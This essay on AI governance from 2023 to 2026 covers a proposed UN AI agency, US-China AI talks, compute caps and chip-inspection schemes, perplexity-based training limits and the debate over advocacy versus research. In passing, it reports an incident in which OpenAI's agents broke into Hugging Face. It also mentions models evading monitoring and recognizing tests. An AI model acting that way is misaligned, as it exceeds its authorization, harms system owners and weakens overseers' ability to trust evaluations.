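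Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Since July 2025, China has been promoting its own organization, with headquarters in Shanghai and more emphasis on sharing AI than on inspecting it. A year after announcing the idea, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. China risks little by supporting shared governance while the United States is certain to refuse it, so its support may be as cynical as some of the support in 1946. No one can tell whether it is until China has to respond to a proposal that would put inspectors in its data centers.

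The US and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised limiting these to a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing like an arms-control deal. After a summit in Washington that September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, went slightly further and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). Trump also brought technology executives together that month to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

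At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres was still urging member states to do more. He asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This leaves open whether an agency would provide the oversight. Guterres's term ends in December, so the deadline will fall in his successor's term. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues consider the choice of successor critical, partly for this reason, in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). At least one candidate wants AI regulated much like nuclear weapons, according to the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

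### Missing detail or missing interest

The agency has not been created, mainly because the governments that would have been subject to it didn't want it. Kratsios rejected the whole idea, so better treaty articles on voting or inspection would not have changed his answer. MIRI's draft treaty supplied that detail in 2025, and a year later the American position was the same. But this is limited evidence that detail doesn't help, because the treaty would halt the most valuable work of some of the world's largest companies. Governments might be more receptive to a complete draft of a milder agency.

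The best time to find out would have been the second half of 2023, when the Secretary-General was in favor, OpenAI's leaders had endorsed the idea, and China and the United States signed the same declaration at Bletchley. But nobody had a charter to show them. The idea was also easy to endorse because it was vague. Some of that support would probably have disappeared once a draft specified that foreign inspectors would enter OpenAI's data centers and see what it was training.

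Detail matters more once governments want something, and they now seem to want warning of accidents. The United States and China have agreed on a channel, but there is still no common definition of which incidents to report through it. The nuclear precedent is encouraging. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by that September countries had adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They were able to act that quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before, when hardly any government was interested.

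## Capping the computing power used in training

A compute cap is a limit on training compute, set by a treaty or a national law. Although the rule is a single number, which makes this look like the simplest of the seven jobs, somebody still has to choose the number, decide how it should change over time, and find a way to catch anyone who exceeds it.

### Why computing power looked governable

Developers need data, algorithms and chips to train a model. Anyone with a copy of the data or the algorithms can pass them on at almost no cost. But chips are physical goods and excludable, meaning that a seller can withhold them. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the buildings and power supply needed to run large numbers of them are hard to hide.

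Compute is also easy to measure. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so by the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens its training took

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

Someone who knows nothing about the model can work from the hardware instead:

training compute = chips × seconds × useful operations per second on each chip

Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. At that rate, training GPT-3 in 90 days would take about 100 chips, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000. Very few companies had that many in 2023, so a regulator watching for runs of that size would have had few sites to inspect.

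### Five years of work on monitoring

Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined how hardware and its concentrated supply chain affect who can build AI. In a 2020 paper, Brundage and colleagues suggested that an AI lab measure the compute used in one of its projects in great detail, as a trial. They also wanted governments to pay for more computing power for academics, who could then check companies' claims. In 2021, Lennart Heim, who later joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, began a series of posts on compute and its governance. The same year, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should monitor AI development.

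These writers wanted to measure and monitor compute, but none of them set a limit on how much anyone could use. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list last updated in July 2023, includes more than twenty works from before 2023, and none of their titles mentions a cap on training. Titles are weak evidence, and someone may well have suggested a cap in a forum comment or a private document. But if a worked-out proposal existed, people in the field did not pass it around.

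Slowing AI down was an unpopular subject when Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. She published it partly because she thought people worried about the technology had dismissed the option too quickly.

### How chip inspections would work

The most detailed plan for enforcing a limit came out in March 2023, the same month as the pause letter. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how inspectors could find out whether anyone had used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to do this without making companies reveal their models or data, and without affecting home computers.

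The scheme starts with the chip's built-in software, which would briefly pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it, a short string of digits that in practice only that exact copy could produce. The moments have to be random because a cheat who knew the schedule could swap in a harmless model just before each copy was made.

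At the data center, the developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Repeating a run with the same data and settings gives nearly the same weights, so repeating one from a false record should not produce the weights that the chip logged. After confirming that a record was genuine, inspectors could work out how much compute the run had used.

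Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory onward, which would give inspectors a complete list to sample from. Inspectors would check each sampled chip's serial number to make sure the owner had not secretly sold the chip. They would then read its log and look for signs of tampering.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. If a share q of all chips holds evidence of the run, the number n they must sample for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one is given by

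1 − (1 − q)^n = 0.9, so n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − q)

Shavit worked through a case with 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of about 10^25 operations would occupy roughly 1,300 of them for a month, or about 1 in 8,000. Inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

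A lower limit takes much more work to enforce. With 10 million H100s, catching runs of 10^25 operations takes about 77,000 checks a year, while catching runs the size of GPT-3's takes 2.4 million. The method is also reliable only for runs at least twice the limit, because logs from before a run passes the limit contain no evidence of a violation. Inspectors who want to enforce a limit exactly therefore have to look for runs that have reached half of it.

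Shavit called his scheme a high-level design with unsolved problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and governments might not be able to find them all. The same chips run climate models, and there was no simple way to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to stay outside the scheme. Someone who completed a forbidden run could then copy the model undetected. The design also did not specify who would employ the inspectors or what the penalties would be.

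Shavit thought inspectors could enforce a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, among other rules. He left the choice of thresholds to later work because researchers could not yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its training compute.

### A pause and a moving ceiling

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023. Its signers, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They did not say how to measure a system's power. If they meant training compute, only OpenAI knew the limit, because it had not disclosed how much it used to train GPT-4. Outside estimates later put the figure at around 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

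A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* for a ceiling on training compute that would fall as training methods improved. Others discussed a ceiling that would rise automatically, for example starting at 10^26 operations in 2023 and doubling every year. Companies could have accepted a rising ceiling much more easily, since it would have let them keep training larger models. In October Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global compute cap in *Taking control* (2023).

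The field proposed several conflicting caps within months of each other in 2023. An official who asked where to set the cap would have been told 10^26 operations, rising over time, or a lower figure, falling over time, or the amount used to train GPT-4.

### Why governments chose thresholds

Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The EU's AI Act set its general threshold at 10^25, which GPT-4 had passed if outside estimates were right. A model above that threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can also apply the stricter duties for systemic-risk models to a model below it.

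Setting a reporting threshold at the wrong level does little harm. If it is too low, developers of some harmless models have to file paperwork, and if it is too high, officials hear about a dangerous model late. The wrong cap is more serious, because it can forbid a useful product or permit a dangerous one with the government's apparent approval. Nobody in 2023 knew how much compute made a model dangerous, and the tests that might have shown it were not ready.

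Biden also had much clearer authority to demand information than to forbid training. The Defense Production Act let his administration question companies about their work, but no statute required companies to get permission to train a model. A national cap would also have bound only American companies, which would have had to trust that Chinese companies were limiting their training too. The logging chips in Shavit's plan did not exist, whereas companies could start filing reports within months.

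Officials in Washington and Brussels had nevertheless adopted the unit that people in the field had recommended for years, and few of the field's other ideas got into law as quickly.

### How a fixed number wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, after t years,

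compute needed for a given ability = original compute / 6^t

At a sixfold reduction each year, the computing power needed to produce a given ability falls by a factor of 216 over three years. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in 2026, roughly 1.5 times the amount used to train GPT-3. A developer who needed 32,000 chips for 90 days in 2023 would need about 150 chips for the same period in 2026.

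Effective compute accounts for these gains by measuring how much compute a developer would have needed in 2023 to train an equally capable model. The table shows how much effective compute two ceilings would allow, and what ceiling would keep capability at the 2023 level.

| Year | Effective compute under a fixed ceiling of 10^26 | Effective compute if the ceiling doubles yearly | Ceiling that holds ability constant |
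|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The doubling ceiling lets effective compute grow twelvefold a year, so it is hardly a limit. Yudkowsky was right that a ceiling has to fall to keep models from becoming more capable. But it would have to fall by five sixths every year, and by 2026 inspectors would be looking for training runs of about a twentieth of 10^25 operations. That would take about twenty times as many checks under Shavit's method.

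The 216-fold figure probably overstates what someone with a small cluster can do. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, one technique raises efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and 4-fold at 10^25. A developer with 150 chips in 2026 might therefore fall well short of what 32,000 chips could do in 2023. However, a ceiling on training compute hardly restricts the improvements that need little compute, such as giving a model tools, which Davidson and Denain studied in 2023.

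### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records. The next day on LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan had said only "most".

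This matters for American law because California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act use the same figure. If Nesov is right about the largest models, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California and has to publish its safety framework. But developers also have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and that requirement would not cover a Claude model trained with fewer operations than that, however capable it was.

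From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The European threshold is ten times lower and has remained more useful, and the Commission can change it without a new law.

Triggers other than compute are also hard to set. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047.

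Kaplan's disclosure is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a reporting law, because a treaty's inspectors have to find people who are hiding. backslashN worried that clusters too small for inspectors to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods discovered since then have cut the compute needed by a factor of three. On those numbers, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, which is a large and visible run. Outsiders can't check his guesses because Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

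### The ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. The 10^24 limit is about a twentieth of the outside estimate for GPT-4's training, and it is also where developers' first duties would have begun under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill.

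Owners would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The drafters could therefore leave smaller clusters unmonitored with little risk that one would exceed the ceiling.

They also wanted to ban research that makes training more efficient. Without such a ban, if efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations in late 2028 would achieve as much as one of about 2 × 10^26 in 2025. The ban is the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because researchers need far fewer chips to develop a better algorithm than to exploit it fully.

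### Limiting the research instead of the run

A year later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, a co-founder of the Center for AI Policy, proposed limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. This would slow efficiency research without banning it. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. A company would log every job its chips ran and the hours it took. Dean and Larsen thought basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

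A cap requires a rule for which computing jobs count toward it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expected companies to relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather restrict some harmless projects than miss ones that speed up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they wanted companies to be able to use the freed computing power for safety work.

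### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how good a model is at predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss. To calculate it, they take a text the model has not seen and look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

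log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. The measure applies to the model produced by pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by finding a more efficient method.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He also published OpenAI's scores, which companies rarely do.

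*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes those scores for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI matches a year of its earlier progress in under two months, so developers would have little time to negotiate each limit. Tests of what the models can do show no matching acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

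The companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average per token. If the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 100, the score is 0.67 with 150 tokens and 0.5 with 200, even though the model predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. Developers would also need to agree on a test text, because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

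In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, sharing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He mainly objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different data and that the test settings varied.

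A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI, and independent evaluators inside the companies would take part. This approach covers more of what makes a model dangerous, but it relies on tests that a model may recognize, whereas a base model's loss on a private text is much harder to distort.

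### A six-week delay

Anthropic had meanwhile slowed down on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay that called for a slowdown. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

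Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists his five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves.

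Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making superintelligence safe would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate the agreement.

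The delayed run may be the largest Anthropic has attempted. Nesov guesses it would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold in California's SB 53. The law would require Anthropic to publish a report when it released a model that size, but would not stop the company from training it.

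## Could the field have been ready, and would it have mattered?

By late 2026, AI companies were debating specific limits on training and publishing data to support their positions. In 2023, officials who asked for a limit got several conflicting numbers, and those who asked for a bill or a treaty didn't get a finished one. People in the field disagree about why. Some think the field had too many researchers and too few advocates, and others think nobody yet knew which policies would help. Some defend the field's choices as reasonable, or deny that 2023 went badly. Congress might also have ignored a finished bill.

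### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which wrote the 2024 model bill. In 2025 he argued in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that the field had put too much into research and too little into advocacy. He went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organizations working on US policy and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to one. He left out technical researchers, government employees and his own staff of ten. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 to one.

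Some researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by supposing that each researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as a professional advocate. That still left almost three researchers for every advocate.

These numbers are rough. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title and kept the list private, partly because some groups avoid being known for AI safety. The count also describes 2025, and nobody seems to have made a similar one for 2022, when the field was much smaller.

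Green-Lowe compared research to surveying on a building site. A crew of 1,000 can keep a full-time surveyor busy, but if two friends are building houses, it makes no sense for one of them to survey all year. He thought the main job in AI governance was to change companies' incentives, which takes political effort, and that research mostly helped by making advocates more effective. There were fewer than 60 full-time advocates in the country, so another paper could help few people. The companies had far more people in Washington. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI.

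Ezra Klein had given 80,000 Hours similar advice in 2023. Political scientists use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for long periods of little policy change interrupted by short bursts of a lot. Klein said that in a burst, lawmakers use the ideas that are already around, from people they trust and preferably know. When Rob Wiblin suggested having ambitious ideas ready in a drawer, Klein wanted them "on the shelf, not in your drawer", where others could reach them. Olvera's database held 443 ideas, but a Senate aide probably couldn't have opened it.

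Klein had also noticed that about seven people matter on almost any issue, and that advocates need to find out who those people listen to. A report with seven readers can be worth writing if five of them are congressional staffers working on the subject. Klein's friends who worried about extinction often had not read Schumer's speech and did not know who Representative Ted Lieu was. He thought this distance from policymaking left officials relying on the companies that built the models.

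There is some evidence that more outreach would have worked. Orpheus got his meetings with a mass email. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, describes how someone with no political network contacted politicians and got a third of them to take extinction risk seriously. AI safety people were very surprised when he told them. But it is much easier for a politician to agree that a risk is serious than to sponsor a bill.

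### Ideas without anyone to draft them

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, good ideas that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail. One was the windfall clause, which the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020. Under the clause, a company would promise in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. The proposal included possible brackets, like those of an income tax, but no wording that a company could put in its charter.

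Another was an antitrust waiver. Competitors risk prosecution if they meet to agree on how they do business, and that could include agreeing on minimum safety standards. LawAI, a legal research group, suggested in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute companies for such meetings. Green-Lowe thought companies weren't very afraid of prosecution, but that the risk gave executives a convenient excuse to tell their engineers no. He knew of nobody who had drafted a waiver letter and asked the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division to sign it.

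| Idea | What Green-Lowe found missing in 2025 | One reader's quick verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Wording for a company's charter or bylaws | Good, but not critical |
| Antitrust waiver | A letter for an official to sign | Good |
| Compulsory insurance | The minimum cover and the permitted exclusions | Could help or harm |
| Crisis hotline with China | Who staffs it, and what happens if nobody answers | Good |
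| Compute monitoring | Who inspects, who pays, and the penalties | Good |

The reader who gave these verdicts, and who stressed not being a policy professional, thought such a backlog was healthy. A few policies probably do most of the good, and many that look promising turn out to be harmful or impractical, so it makes sense to come up with many more ideas than anyone drafts and to discard some at every stage. The reader considered only three of the eleven clearly good and important.

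The reader also asked whether any organization specialized in turning general proposals into bills, and Green-Lowe replied that he didn't know of one. He didn't mind if people proposed five or ten times as many ideas as they drafted, but he objected if they spent five or ten times as long proposing as drafting, because proposing an idea should take much less time than drafting it.

Green-Lowe identifies the problem better in his reply than with his ratio. If the only problem had been a shortage of advocates, the existing ones should have had something to offer. Orpheus was an advocate in the right offices, but he had no bill. Drafting legislation falls somewhere between the two jobs Green-Lowe counted, and hardly anyone was doing it.

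A shortage of advocates also can't explain why the field was unprepared for the jobs that depended on science. More lobbyists in 2022 would not have given testers a reliable way to measure how much a model could help someone build biological weapons, or shown auditors how to read a model's aims from its weights.

### Whether anyone knew what to ask for

The field's largest funder knew of an example of being ready. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) opens with the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, when two foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force on the security of Soviet weapons, and the head of one foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill they had drafted with Carter's help. The program that the bill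 created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in the same essay that he had no concrete list of policy goals for AI and wasn't sure whether some obvious goals would do good or harm. For example, tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk, or they might move development to countries with lower standards.

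This kind of doubt is expensive for a funder. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit

Suppose instead that there is also a 30 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Then it is

0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 10 units, or $100,000 per unit

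The possible gain is the same, but the grant now looks four times as expensive, so a funder with other options will often turn it down.

The doubts lasted until the month ChatGPT came out. Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 knowledgeable people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. It asked them how they would feel about funding 53 possible goals, and what their overall plan was for getting humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI. The organizers ran the survey because they saw limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

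In 2021 a reader with experience of long-term planning in government told Muehlhauser that it had been fairly easy to find useful goals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. Muehlhauser answered that in some cases people thought goals like these wouldn't matter much, not that they were harmful. So when people in the field said they knew of no good policies, they sometimes meant that they knew of none that would make much difference.

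Muehlhauser published his twelve tentative ideas in April 2023, and wrote that "much has changed" since his earlier doubts. After Orpheus described his meetings in Congress, readers argued about what had changed. One thought people had finally worked out what to request, as Muehlhauser's essay suggests. This reader knew of someone in AI safety who had been gaining influence in government but left for research because the field had nothing to ask for. Another thought the main cause was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject respectable, so officials suddenly wanted suggestions. A third pointed out that the public proposals hadn't become much more concrete, and thought people were mostly sharing ideas they already had.

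The timing supports the two who doubted that research was the cause. Research would probably have produced requests gradually, and in more detail than one-line ideas. Collections of proposals also existed before 2022. The reading list *AI policy ideas* includes one from 2020, by Brundage and colleagues, and a follow-up from 2021. The field lacked agreement on which ideas were worth a lawyer's time. The person who quit government work is still good evidence that the lack of agreement did damage, because that person had the access that Green-Lowe wanted more people to have.

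By 2025 Green-Lowe thought the time for such doubts was over. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* he reduced his preferred policies to one principle, that a company should have to check with someone else before it deploys a billion-dollar model. That could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or a safety researcher with legal protection. He argued that this would help however fast AI developed. He may be right, but the principle doesn't specify what the auditor should check.

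For people who remain unsure, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term and building the government's capacity to act later. Someone could have asked for that in 2022 without first settling which rules would be best.

### Preparing for many possible futures

Several people in the July 2023 LessWrong discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* thought the question relied heavily on hindsight. One pointed out that the field might have prepared for many futures that never happened. Another recalled that in the early 2000s many people expected a lone genius to build advanced AI in a basement, in which case there would have been little point in building relationships with Congress.

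A former member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described how few people were available to prepare. Around 2019, someone there predicted that AI ethics and AI safety researchers would fall out badly once the subject became mainstream, and suggested paying them to attend each other's conferences. Nobody had time to organize it. The institute had dozens of topics like this that each deserved a whole organization but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. The senior staff were busy with work that seemed more valuable even in hindsight, such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which people at the United Nations read.

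Expectations about timing mattered too. In 2021 Muehlhauser guessed that if a critical period for AI came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He advised people to build skills and credibility for it, which was sensible for someone who expected to be needed in 2035. The industry researcher who wished that more "huge asks" had been ready gave a similar reason, saying they had expected the field's requests to grow slowly as it convinced more people.

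But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in the same discussion that in 2022 he expected a flood of interest. He thought language models would soon score well enough on MMLU, a standard test, that Google would see them as a threat to its search engine. At a rich person's party that year, he met well-connected people who were becoming much more anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work and spent his time on a writing competition, an overview of catastrophic risks, a textbook, and a paper on natural selection among AI systems. He held the paper back until GPT-4 came out.

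All of these projects explained why AI was dangerous. Hendrycks ran the organization Orpheus was working with the next spring, when he went to Congress without a draft bill. So foresight alone didn't produce the bill that staffers asked for. Hendrycks had less than a year, and explaining the danger to a public that hadn't heard the argument may have been more urgent. But the lack of a bill suggests that people in the field saw their task as persuading others, and had given little thought to what a persuaded official would want next.

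Plans go out of date, but drafters can revise a bill, as the Center for AI Policy did in 2025 to make its own more appealing to Republicans. The field's small size excuses a good deal, including its absence from standards committees that meet for years, but not really the lack of a draft bill, which Green-Lowe points out can be as short as three pages.

Some participants blamed attitudes more than numbers. A volunteer organizer who had built several public websites on AI safety wrote that the field had few doers compared to thinkers, and that some thinkers discouraged broad outreach. A 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk caused a dispute on LessWrong because it seemed too political. One participant thought such disputes had put people off doing work that many readers later considered necessary.

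### Whether 2023 went badly

The participant who rejected the whole premise pointed to the speed of the change. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and just after the embarrassing collapse of FTX, extinction from AI had become a semi-respectable concern and the Center for AI Safety had gathered well-known signatories for a statement about it. In this participant's view, 20 years of groundwork had succeeded, and only people who wanted strict international treaties had reason to call the result a failure.

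Someone who had worked in Washington for about 18 months added that the field's policy people there mostly had ordinary jobs in think tanks and government, and seldom posted on LessWrong. This person knew 10 to 20 of them fairly well and had met about a hundred. The policy people had already had some success limiting China's access to advanced chips.

Governments also adopted compute thresholds, an idea the field had promoted for years, and founded institutes to test models. These are evidence that the field had something ready, but they don't show that it could have supplied the other things officials wanted.

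Klein was cautious about the attention itself. Wiblin thought enough people were now worried for the field to turn from persuasion to concrete proposals. Klein answered that he had often seen years of apparent agreement lead to nothing, and cited climate change and immigration as big issues on which Congress struggled to act. He thought strong legislation was more likely to come from a committee working quietly on a subject few people were fighting about.

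### A finished bill and an unproductive Congress

The Center for AI Policy did much of what Green-Lowe and Klein recommended. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and it never had more than ten full-time staff. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, ran 20 events and wrote a complete bill. Green-Lowe described its main strategy as getting legislation ready, telling people about it and preparing for a crisis.

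Three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to their AI bills, including changes that strengthened a safety office and protected its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on a historically unproductive Congress. His account comes from an appeal for donations, so he had reason to describe the Center's work favorably. A former employee later wrote that nobody really knew how much difference it had made.

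The Center closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Green-Lowe thought major funders undervalued advocacy because most of their staff were academic researchers. The former employee agreed that funders set the bar too high, but also thought the Center had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs. Two of its founders had left early amid disagreements over its direction.

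This history is an imperfect test of whether politics would have defeated any proposal. The bill had no sponsor when it was released, which suggests that having a text ready is not enough. But it came out in 2024, after Schumer's forums and Biden's order, and would have created one of the most ambitious licensing systems anyone had proposed. Donors, not Congress, ended the Center's attempt, about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was the kind of incident the Center had been preparing for.

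Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window was too small for the field's ambitions. Advocates wanted binding rules for dangers that mostly didn't exist yet. Companies would have felt the costs immediately, while the benefits were years away and hard to see. Some officials left meetings thinking AI-assisted pathogens were an urgent threat, and advocates lost credibility when early studies found little effect. The fight over SB 1047 also left an organized opposition that would be prepared for the next fight.

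If Leicht is right, more advocates with better-drafted bills might have made things worse. He would have used the window to found and protect public bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which gained expertise without making many enemies. He concedes that this case is weaker if AI could become dangerous without much warning, because then a better moment might never come.

Later events support Leicht only in part. The Trump administration gave the American institute a narrower mission, so a public body wasn't safe from politics either. In California, opponents of regulation didn't stop Newsom from signing SB 53 ten months after Leicht's article, although the bill's sponsors had asked for much less than before.

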